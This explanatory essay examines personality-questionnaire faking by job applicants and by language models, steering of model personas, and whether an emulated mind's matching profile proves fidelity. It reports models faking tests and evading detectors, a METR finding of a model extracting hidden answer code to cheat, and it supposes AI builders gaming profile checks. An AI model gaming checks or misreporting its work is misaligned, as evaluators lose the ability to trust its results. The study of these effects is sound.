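Faking is harder to detect in applicants than in experiments, partly because applicants fake less on average. In the Army experiment, the uncoached fakers raised their scores half as much as the coached ones, and the social desirability scale detected them less than half as often. Applicants who fake heavily may be about as easy to detect as participants in experiments, but moderate fakers will be much harder to detect.

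Applicants may also fake differently from people told to fake, who can simply give the best answer every time. Many of the police applicants apparently started from the truth and improved it. People answer more slowly when they edit the truth and faster when they fake outright, so a classifier trained mainly on one kind of faking could easily miss the other.

The honest comparison groups are unrealistic too. Their members have nothing at stake, whereas an honest applicant may be nervous, reread the statements and think carefully before answering. A classifier that has learned to associate slow answers with faking could wrongly flag such an applicant as faking.

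Experiments usually contain about as many fakers as honest people. When fakers are a minority, a method with the same hit rate and false-positive rate as in the experiments will be wrong about a larger share of the people it flags.

### What a flag means for one applicant

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 30 percent of them fake. A test catches 70 percent of the fakers and clears 80 percent of the honest people.

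| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Honest | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 350 people the test flags, 210 (60 percent) faked. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would also turn away the other 140, who were honest, and would still have 90 fakers among the remaining 650 applicants.

In general, if π is the share of applicants who fake, h is the hit rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

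share of flagged people who faked = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

If only 10 percent of applicants faked, the same test would flag 70 fakers and 180 honest people, so only 28 percent of its flags would be correct. If half of them faked, 78 percent would be correct. The employer doesn't know the true share, and estimates for real applicants vary widely, so knowing the test's accuracy isn't enough to tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

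A stricter cutoff makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more fakers. The table below applies the Army results for uncoached fakers to the same 1,000 applicants. The item-response index is Zickar and Drasgow's likelihood ratio for two traits.

| Method and false-positive rate | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Fakers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
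| Social desirability scale, 5% | 84 | 35 | 71% | 216 |
| Item-response index, 5% | 78 | 35 | 69% | 222 |
| Social desirability scale, 0.5% | 3 | 3 or 4 | 46% | 297 |
| Item-response index, 0.5% | 27 | 3 or 4 | 89% | 273 |

With the strictest cutoff, nearly nine in ten of the people the item-response index flags are fakers, so a flag might justify a follow-up interview. But the index misses 273 of the 300 fakers, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that an applicant faked only from 30 percent to 28 percent.

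### Honest-looking answers and the person they describe

All of these methods check for signs that someone has not answered honestly, usually by giving overly desirable answers. Some check for claims of unlikely virtue or of knowledge the person cannot have, others for mismatches between statements, and others use the time people take to answer. None of them can establish that honest-looking answers belong to a given person.

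Suppose someone copies the BFI-2 answers of a stranger who candidly described himself as lazy, untidy and anxious. The answers give a false description of the person who submits them, but they contain no implausible virtues and are as consistent with one another as they were when the stranger gave them. Only the response times might look odd, and someone who also had the stranger's response times could copy those too.

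An emulation tuned to a candid recorded profile would be in the same position. Its builder would be trying to match the person's answers, including the faults the person admitted, and would have no reason to make any answer look more desirable.

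## Language models that answer personality questionnaires

Without an emulation, nobody can test how closely a builder could tune one to a recorded profile. The nearest systems researchers can test are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, they can answer questions, including personality questionnaires. Researchers can deliberately change a model's questionnaire answers and then check whether its behaviour in other tasks also changes.

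### Models that look good

In an early comparison, Phillips and Robie (2023) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper to fake two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. Most of the models matched or beat a sample of students on the easy test but did less well on the hard one. GPT-4 did best, faking better on average than 99.6 percent of the students on the easy test and 91.8 percent on the hard one. If the students' scores were normally distributed, GPT-4 was about 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the easy test and 1.4 on the hard one.

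Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from a test publisher, adds detail on this study and a follow-up. The researchers gave the models job descriptions and told them to give ideal answers, and the students were faking too. The models did less well on integrity than on traits such as conscientiousness. Their answers also fitted the job less closely when the researchers reset the model before each item, leaving it with only what it had learned in training.

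A model can also give more flattering answers without being told to fake. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave eight models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's answers were more flattering when it saw more statements at once.

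| Trait | GPT-4's score, 1 statement at a time | GPT-4's score, 20 at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, compared with 0.6 to 0.72 for people told to fake their answers. All eight models changed in the same direction. With batches of ten, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, with Llama 3 at 0.98.

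Salecha and colleagues think the models detected that they were taking a personality test. Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey made its answers more flattering even when it saw only one statement, and the effect was about as large as that of showing it five statements at once. So even if a model's earlier answers in a batch influence its later ones, that can't be the whole explanation.

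Some of the change may come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. When the researchers reworded every statement to describe the opposite end of its trait, the change fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Paraphrasing the statements or shuffling their order made little difference.

In this experiment, one unaltered model can produce two very different profiles, depending on how many statements it is given at once. The experiment can't show whether anything like deliberate faking happens in a model.

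A model's default profile depends partly on its training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their trait scores varied less across repeats of the questionnaire. This may be a side effect of developers training assistants to be pleasant and even-tempered.

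### ChatGPT against working adults

Language models did less well in later experiments than in Phillips and Robie's. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 ChatGPT runs. According to Hogrefe, both groups received a job description and had to present themselves as favourably as possible for that job. Without coaching, ChatGPT could raise some of the relevant trait scores but did not consistently beat the people.

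The difference from the earlier results could arise because working adults know better than students what employers want, or because the experiments used different tests. Hogrefe concludes that how well models fake depends on the trait and the testing situation.

Robie and colleagues also tested whether an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire would detect the faking. When coaching the humans and ChatGPT, they said that the assessment included tools for detecting faking. The coaching hardly changed either group's impression management scores, but it lowered ChatGPT's overclaiming scores enough that they no longer differed meaningfully from those of the human fakers.

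The results may differ because the two methods require different things of a faker. A model trained on a great deal of text can probably tell many invented items from real ones, so a warning may be enough to stop it from claiming them. Lowering an impression management score means giving less flattering answers to particular statements, which conflicts with the instruction to look good. A warning that such a scale exists doesn't reveal which statements belong to it. People who read a chapter on avoiding lie-detection scales lowered their impression management scores, so more detailed coaching might have worked on ChatGPT too.

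The 100 ChatGPT runs are also repeated samples from one system rather than the equivalent of 100 people, and they differ because of randomness in its output. Another 100 runs would give a more precise estimate for that version of ChatGPT but wouldn't show how well another model would do.

Language models can be a problem for employers even if they don't outdo the best human fakers, because faking with a model takes much less skill than faking alone. Someone who has no idea what a job requires can paste the job description and the questionnaire into a chatbot. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29 to 38 percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to help complete a recruitment assessment, though such stated intentions are a loose guide to what applicants do.

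### Three ways to shape a profile

Answering a questionnaire to look good for a job is a different task from reproducing one person's profile. Researchers have three main ways to move a language model toward a chosen profile.

The simplest method is prompting, which means putting a description of the desired personality in the text the model receives. The description might be a list of adjectives, a short biography or a set of trait scores. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so the effect lasts only while the description remains in the conversation.

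In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as conversations in which one speaker is markedly introverted. This training adjusts the model's weights, so the new profile does not depend on a prompt.

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it is producing an answer. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To steer a model toward extraversion, researchers can record its activations on extraverted and introverted text, average each set, and subtract:

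v = average activation for extraverted text − average activation for introverted text

While the model answers, they add a multiple of v to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the extraverted average is (3, 1) and the introverted average is (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). A negative α pushes the model toward introversion, and a very large α, positive or negative, makes its output incoherent.

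*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) describes the trade-offs between ways of shaping a model's personality. Fine-tuning is reliable across many situations but needs a lot of data and computing power. Prompting is flexible and needs little of either, but other text in the conversation easily disrupts it. Researchers hope that steering will be more reliable than prompting and need less data and computing power than fine-tuning.

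Frising and Balcells used the whole range of trait scores, instead of only the two extremes, to find their steering directions. They had the model Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Hamlet to Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. They then recorded the model's activations as it responded to other questions in character, and used linear regression to find the direction in which activations changed as a trait score rose.

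### How closely a model can match a given profile

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested 18 language models. They first checked whether the models' scores followed the patterns expected of personality scores. For example, a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with its extraversion score on another, and less strongly with its scores on other traits. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, the larger models with instruction training passed such checks, while small models and base models gave inconsistent answers. The researchers could then set traits to chosen levels, and the effects also appeared in text the models generated.

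A chosen level of extraversion is a much simpler target than a real person's combination of five scores. The four models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested did poorly when they had only people's Facebook posts. The team also gave the same models each person's actual Big Five scores and the whole BFI-2, and told them to give answers consistent with the scores. The researchers measured the error separately for people in the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter on each trait.

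GPT-4 came closest. In all three groups, it did better on extraversion and neuroticism than a baseline that drew scores at random from the distribution in a large population sample. Its advantage was less consistent for the other three traits. Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, often did well in the middle group but were little better than the baseline at one or both ends.

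Errors at the extremes are easy to miss in an average. When GPT-4 had only the Facebook posts and answered each statement separately, its average error for openness was 0.50 points, but the error was about 0.2 points for people in the highest quarter and about 1.1 points for those in the lowest.

These results are surprisingly weak, because an ordinary computer program could do the task perfectly. The invented test taker with a conscientiousness score of 4.08 had 49 points across 12 statements, so a program with the scoring key only has to choose 12 answers that add up to 49 after reverse scoring. The models had to translate a personality description into answers without being told to do this arithmetic. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore tested how well models understand a profile, and a builder who only wants the scores to match doesn't need that understanding.

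A builder could also match the trait scores with many different sets of answers. For example, about 558,000 sets of 12 answers add up to 49. A builder who had only the scores would be very unlikely to reproduce the original answer sheet.

Steering can change questionnaire answers too. Frising and Balcells showed Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that described it best. As they increased the steering strength, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements however strongly they steered it towards introversion. Steering had little visible effect on its answers to open-ended requests, such as describing a difficult decision, although they judged this by reading the answers without scoring them.

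Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, got much stronger effects in open-ended answers. They argue that earlier studies tried too narrow a range of steering strengths. They increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent, then chose the best setting before that point. To test the models, they gave them situations such as seeing a group of children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and asked them to write what they would do. The best kind of steering beat a well-established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13.

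The researchers' scoring method may have favoured steering. They scored how strongly each answer expressed a trait with a classifier trained on the same collection of statements they used to find the steering directions. Text that merely sounded like those statements could therefore have scored well. Steering one trait also changed others in combinations that differ from those in people, which would be a problem for anyone trying to match all five traits at once.

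### Whether behaviour follows the answers

People who call themselves agreeable usually behave more agreeably than people who don't, though the link is far from perfect. Han and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire and behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that most would earn points and some would lose them. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

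To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. They counted a model as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is close to chance.

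Han and colleagues then used prompts to give the models an agreeable persona, and used logistic regression to test how well a model's scores predicted whether it had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (e^β, with β = 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (β = 0.03), so sycophancy predicted the persona no better than chance.

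The researchers tried three ways of writing the persona. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was always between about 3.6 and 4.4, while the one for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The coefficient of 0.32 was statistically significant, so at least one version of the persona probably did affect sycophancy, but the effect was small (a factor of 1.4). Similarly, a persona with strong self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation and conscientiousness but had no clear effect on risk-taking.

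Part of this gap would also appear in people. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, point out that in people, questionnaires and behavioural tasks meant to measure the same thing correlate only between about 0 and .20. With a correlation of .20, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the questionnaire should score only 0.4 standard deviations above average on the task. A single laboratory task is a noisy measure of how someone generally behaves, so Han and colleagues would have found fairly weak links even if the models had been like people. That doesn't explain why so many of the significant links went the wrong way.

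### Questions written for models

The Big Five describe how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways. If so, a model's answers to a human questionnaire could fail to predict its behaviour because the questions are about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers.

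He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The scores were very consistent, and the same five traits emerged in the first 15 runs and the last 15.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 of the tested models' responses to ordinary requests. 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human ratings and the language models' ratings correlated .51 on average, so the tested models' behaviour differed in ways that observers could recognize. The tested models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with the human ratings.

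| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

For comparison, students' BFI-2 self-ratings of conscientiousness correlated .53 with acquaintances' ratings in Soto and John's study. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the acquaintances had known the students for some time, while Contreras's raters saw only a few short texts. But those texts were enough for the raters to agree with one another about guardedness, and the models' self-descriptions still did not predict their ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

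With only 25 models, the correlations for single traits are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −.49 to .16 for guardedness and from −.18 to .70 for verbosity. The average across traits is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Verbosity is the most promising exception, and correcting for measurement error raised its correlation to .71. But a model's self-described verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words it wrote.

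Contreras also found a problem with using one language model to check another. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with other models' ratings but only .18 with people's. If he had relied on the model ratings alone, the questionnaire would have appeared to measure responsiveness well. The self-descriptions and the model ratings may both reflect the same picture of how a good assistant sounds. However, this was one result among several and was only just statistically significant.

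### Questionnaires compared with scenarios

Liu and colleagues compared how models answer questionnaires with what they choose in concrete situations. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including three from the conscientiousness scale of the BFI-2. In one, six bags of mixed groceries are in the kitchen, and the model can either sort everything or take things out of the bags as needed. Both options are meant to sound sensible, so that a model can't just choose the more respectable one.

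The researchers put the questionnaire and scenario scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The two differed by 22.7 points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, on which models often scored higher in the questionnaire than in the scenarios.

Some of the difference probably comes from the scales. A model that answers "agree a little" to every statement about being organized would score 75 on the questionnaire. If it chose the organized option in every scenario, it would score 100 on the scenarios. The scores would differ by 25 points even though its answers and choices were consistent. Gaps of 40 or more are harder to explain this way.

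The scenarios gave consistent results: when the researchers split them in half, the two halves produced profiles that correlated .93. But a model's profile when it had to complete a task correlated only about .63 with its profile when it chose for itself. A model therefore doesn't have one behavioural profile for a questionnaire to match, at least not as clearly as a person does.

Liu and colleagues could also change the models' choices directly by steering, even though Han and colleagues' persona prompts had hardly changed models' behaviour. Without steering, seven models chose the target option 21.3 percent of the time on average. Steering toward it raised this to 82.7 percent, and steering away lowered it to 9.6 percent.

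The same choice could still come with different reasons. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B toward being less organized in the grocery scenario, using two steering directions, one taken from text giving reasons for each kind of choice and the other from the final answers. Each led the model to leave the groceries in their bags. With the first, it wrote that it liked to be spontaneous and flexible. With the second, it wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack. A tester who recorded only the choice would have missed this difference.

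### Signs of better agreement

Some results suggest that self-description and behaviour agree better in larger models. In Han and colleagues' study, the links between self-reported traits and behaviour on tasks went in the same direction as in humans 64 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored 43 to 50 percent. Only the figure for the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance.

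Gates Cambridge reports that in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the profiles of larger, instruction-trained models predicted their behaviour. But Cambridge Judge Business School quotes Serapio-García warning that a chatbot can report being very agreeable on a questionnaire and then, with the same prompts, act aggressively in a real task.

The results may conflict because the studies count different things as behaviour. Writing a text in the voice of an extravert is much like answering a questionnaire as one, since both involve describing a character in words. Deciding whether to give in to a user's opinion, or how many cards to turn over, also draws on other things the model has learned about how to respond. If this is right, questionnaire answers would match behaviour best on tasks that resemble self-description. Blas and colleagues' results fit this idea, because their models wrote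 about what they would do, but Liu and colleagues' steering also changed how models carried out tasks.

Using a larger model is not a complete solution either. The 25 models Contreras tested included large recent ones and models specialized for reasoning, and the average agreement was still close to zero.

### The models tested and the comparison with an emulation

Most of the models in these studies were well behind the newest ones by October 2026.

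| Study | Newest model named | Approximate age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Robie | GPT-4 | 3½ years |
| Salecha and colleagues | Llama 3 | 2½ years |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 2 years |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 2 years |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 | 2 years |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3 | 1½ years |
| Blas and colleagues | Qwen3 | 1½ years |
| Contreras | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 months |

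Newer models would probably match a given profile more closely. Di Cursi and colleagues expect this, and GPT-4 already did better than the small models in their study. The failures to match a profile are therefore the results most likely to be out of date. The evidence for a gap between self-description and behaviour is more recent, since Contreras found it in models less than a year old, but nobody knows whether the gap will last.

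Even the newest language model would be only a partial stand-in for an emulation. It learns from text by a vast number of people, can answer as any of them or as a fictional character, and isn't meant to reproduce one particular person's answers. In an accurate emulation, the same processes would produce both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, as they do in the person, so its self-descriptions should predict its behaviour about as well as the original person's did. The fact that language models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour only weakly is therefore no reason to expect the same of an accurate emulation.

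Language models are more informative about an inaccurate emulation that someone has adjusted. Han and colleagues found that persona prompts can change a model's questionnaire answers a great deal while barely changing its behaviour in a related task. The same might happen in an emulation, depending on how the builder adjusted it. Changing only the processes that produce questionnaire answers might leave its other behaviour as it was, while broader changes to the simulated brain could alter both.

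## What a matching profile shows when the builder could aim for it

A tester who sees only an emulation's questionnaire answers can't tell whether tuning changed its behaviour or just its answers. This problem could arise in practice, because people who have proposed copying a mind often want both to compare the copy with records of the original and to adjust it to fit those records.

### Proposals for comparing a copy with its original

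In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) assume that emulation is possible and ask how much biological detail it needs. More detail should make an emulation more like the person, but it costs more. To compare designs, they propose giving the emulation a large battery of standardized tests of memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, and examining how its simulated neurons fire. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the person's. Builders could then optimize an emulation for the highest fidelity their budget allows.

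Linssen and Koene add that builders should use the scores for comparison and not try to improve them. If a person has dyslexia, for example, the emulation should have it too. Under this rule, builders shouldn't make the copy better than the original, but they could still aim for the original's exact scores. Linssen and Koene also expect companies to compete on fidelity and price, and suggest regulating the minimum acceptable fidelity. Competition and regulation would each give companies a reason to tune their emulations to the tests.

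They do call even a comprehensive battery a necessary but not sufficient criterion. They also mention that people may fake their answers to look better or worse than they are, and reply that tests can measure inconsistency and exaggeration. Those measures may help with a test taker who exaggerates, but a builder who already has the right answers doesn't need to exaggerate.

Martine Rothblatt's Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, announced in 2012, starts from a person's stored records instead of a brain scan. She calls the records a mindfile and the software that would bring them to life mindware. Bainbridge (2023), in *Consciousness and Culture*, quotes her plan, in which psychological experts review the person's digitized interactions, interview the software, and compare the two. Communications of the ACM quotes her as wanting mindware to be "highly tunable" so that it accurately reflects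 the person in the mindfile. In her view, software that reflected the person accurately would be a "mind-clone".

The software would draw on the same database that the experts use to judge it, so a close resemblance could mean only that it retrieves the right records. The experts could ask about things the records don't cover, but they would have much less to check its answers against.

Bainbridge (2006) distinguishes two ways of transferring a personality, by charting the connections between neurons or by recording how the person behaves and answers questions. He has mostly worked on the second. *Whole-Personality Emulation* (Bainbridge, 2012) describes collecting questionnaire answers from 3,267 people in the United States through their phones, as a step toward artificial agents "calibrated to match the personality profiles of specific people". The profile is the design target in this plan,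 so a match would mainly confirm that the calibration had worked.

Bainbridge's own data also show why that target is narrower than a personality. He collected answers from 5,081 people, who rated how well each of 100 Big Five statements described them and how good it is for a person to have that quality. The two ratings correlated at .54 for loving order and regularity. He concludes that both questions partly measure what people value, and that observing people's behaviour in several real settings would make the measurement more valid. In 2006 he had written that a self-rating is arguably a measure of self-image, and had suggested a visit of several days during which trained technicians would observe the person as well as give tests and questionnaires.

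Researchers have since built simpler agents by giving a language model interviews with real people. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes one such project. A reporter who tried one of these agents for Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* concluded that they may imitate only a small part of a personality.

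Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, proposes a different check, in which the original person questions the copy about passwords, secrets, preferences and recent dreams. He says that only a perfect copy could answer every question as the original would. That standard is reasonable for passwords but too strict for preferences, since even people who answer honestly change some answers when they retake a questionnaire.

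### How much a match should change a tester's mind

No experiment can yet show how often a good or bad emulation would match a record, so what follows is reasoning, with invented probabilities.

Here, an emulation is faithful if it thinks and acts as the person would, apart from ordinary variation, and altered if it differs in some important way. For example, Linssen and Koene point out that a computer reconstructing a brain from images can miss connections between neurons, which could erase or distort memories. An emulation altered in this way might still describe itself as tidy and anxious, as the person did.

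A match is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful emulations match more often than altered ones. In terms of odds,

odds of faithful after a match = odds before × (share of faithful emulations that match / share of altered emulations that match)

Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the emulation is faithful, and that 90 percent of faithful emulations and 10 percent of altered ones would match the recorded profile. A match is then nine times as likely from a faithful emulation as from an altered one (0.9 / 0.1 = 9), so it raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance that the emulation is faithful.

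Now suppose that builders tune all of the altered emulations, and 90 percent of those then match too. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even, however close the match is.

If builders tune only half of the altered emulations, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 percent of them will match. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which gives a 64 percent chance that a matching emulation is faithful.

| Share of altered emulations tuned | Share of altered emulations that match | Chance that a matching emulation is faithful |
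|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 83% |
| 25% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
| All | 90% | 50% |

When builders tune one in ten altered emulations to match the recorded profile, the chance that a matching emulation is altered rises from 10 to 17 percent. The possibility of tuning therefore weakens a match as evidence, even if the tester doesn't know whether this builder tuned the emulation.

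Even odds may also be too high a starting probability, since emulating a brain is likely to go wrong in many ways. If the tester starts with a 20 percent chance that the emulation is faithful, a match raises it to 69 percent without tuning, but only to 31 percent if builders tune half of the altered emulations.

The 10 percent figure depends on whose profile it is. Generic answers come fairly close to most people's, so an altered emulation of someone with an average profile might match 40 percent of the time without any tuning. At that rate, an emulation that matched would have a 69 percent chance of being faithful. Accidental matches are less likely for people with unusual profiles, but a builder could tune an emulation to match those profiles just as easily.

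Adding questionnaires helps only if the builder hasn't aimed at those too. Two tests with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would together raise even odds to 81 to 1, if their errors were independent. If the builder had tuned altered emulations to match both records as often as faithful ones do, the odds would still be even.

### Goodhart's law

The loss of evidence in these examples is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

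AI benchmarks are a common example. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that once developers optimize a model for a benchmark, by including its questions in the training data or by other means, the score increasingly measures the optimization. A recorded profile is a benchmark with one set of correct answers, so a builder who can see it is in much the same position as a developer who has the test questions.

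Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. All four could affect an emulation.

- Regressional failure happens because the measure and the goal don't correlate perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The emulation that best matches a profile will usually owe part of its score to luck.
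- Extremal failure happens when optimization produces cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Questionnaires have some validity for human beings, whose brains all developed in broadly similar ways. A heavily adjusted simulation might be unlike any human brain, and its answers might say little about its behaviour.
- Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing the thing it usually goes with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, although making an answer longer doesn't improve it. Changing what an emulation says about its tidiness may leave it just as untidy.
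- Adversarial failure happens when someone deliberately games the measure.

Goodhart's law doesn't make every target useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model,

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, M and G can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these results, from optimization that stays useful to optimization that does harm.

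For an emulation, M is how well the profile matches and G is how faithful the emulation is. Suppose a builder makes 1,000 versions. In 995 of them, the discrepancy comes from many small errors, so a better match tends to mean a more faithful emulation. The other five contain a component that looks up the recorded answers and repeats them. Those five will have the best scores whatever the rest of the simulation is like, so a builder who picks the best match will choose one of them.

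*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a measure needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will face. Decades of research have validated personality questionnaires on people, including people trying to look good, but nobody has validated one on minds that someone else could adjust to fit the answers.

### Selection, open tuning and deception

A builder can produce a misleading match without changing the emulation's answers at all. It is enough to make many versions and submit the one that matches best. If each altered version independently has a chance *p* of matching, the chance that at least one of *N* versions matches is

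1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one altered emulation matches is 65 percent with ten versions and 90 percent with 22, the same as for a faithful emulation in the earlier example. Nearly identical versions would tend to pass or fail together, so the builder would need more of them.

The builder may not think of this as cheating. A team might try several ways of simulating neurons, see that some give personalities closer to the record, and reasonably, perhaps correctly, conclude that those methods work better. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple model of choosing the best of N candidates by an imperfect measure. In this model, if the measure's correlation with real quality is ρ, a fraction ρ² of the gain in score is genuine.

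Suppose match scores correlate .5 with faithfulness and both are normally distributed. A quarter of any gain in score from selection then reflects greater faithfulness, and the rest is luck. The highest-scoring of ten versions should score about 1.54 standard deviations above average, of which 0.38 reflects faithfulness. The highest-scoring of 1,000 should score about 3.24 above average, of which 0.81 reflects faithfulness. Choosing from more versions produces a more faithful emulation on average, but the part of the score due to luck also grows, from 1.16 to 2.43 standard deviations.

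A tester who knows how many versions of the emulation the builder tried can allow for the builder having chosen the one that matched the profile best. If the builder reports only that version, the tester will overestimate how closely it resembles the person.

In open tuning, the builder adjusts the emulation's parameters and repeats the questionnaire until the answers are close enough to the recorded profile. The builder may disclose this and sincerely believe that it makes the emulation more accurate. It might, if the same error affected both the emulation's answers and the rest of its behaviour. But persona prompts changed language models' self-descriptions far more than their behaviour in related tasks, so a builder can't assume that correcting the answers has corrected anything else.

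Deception requires a builder who knows or suspects that the emulation is altered and wants the tester to believe otherwise. For example, the builder might have changed the person's loyalties and then tuned the profile to hide the change. This may take little tuning, since the Big Five don't measure whom a person is loyal to. A deceptive builder would also hide the tuning and the number of versions, so the tester couldn't correct for either.

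If the builder is an AI system, it could produce a misleading match without planning to deceive anyone about the person's identity. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. An AI system told to make an emulation pass a profile check might likewise find it easier to match the recorded profile than to reproduce the person.

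### How little a profile contains

A questionnaire with 60 statements and five possible answers to each has 5⁶⁰ possible answer sheets. The most information it can hold is therefore

60 × log₂ 5 = about 139 bits

which fits into 18 bytes, about as much storage as 18 letters of plain text. The true amount is lower, because some answers are more common than others and people who call themselves lazy also tend to call themselves disorganized.

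The trait scores contain even less information. Each BFI-2 trait score comes from a total between 12 and 60, so it has 49 possible values. All five together hold at most 5 × log₂ 49 ≈ 28 bits.

Bainbridge's phone questionnaire used an eight-point scale, so his 100 self-ratings could hold at most 100 × log₂ 8 = 300 bits. Adding the ratings of how good each quality is would double that. Longer questionnaires can hold more, but still far less information than a brain.

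The human brain has around 86 billion neurons, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?*. An emulation with only one adjustable bit per neuron, and none for the connections, would have more than 600 million times as many bits as the answer sheet. A builder could therefore match all 60 answers in an enormous number of ways.

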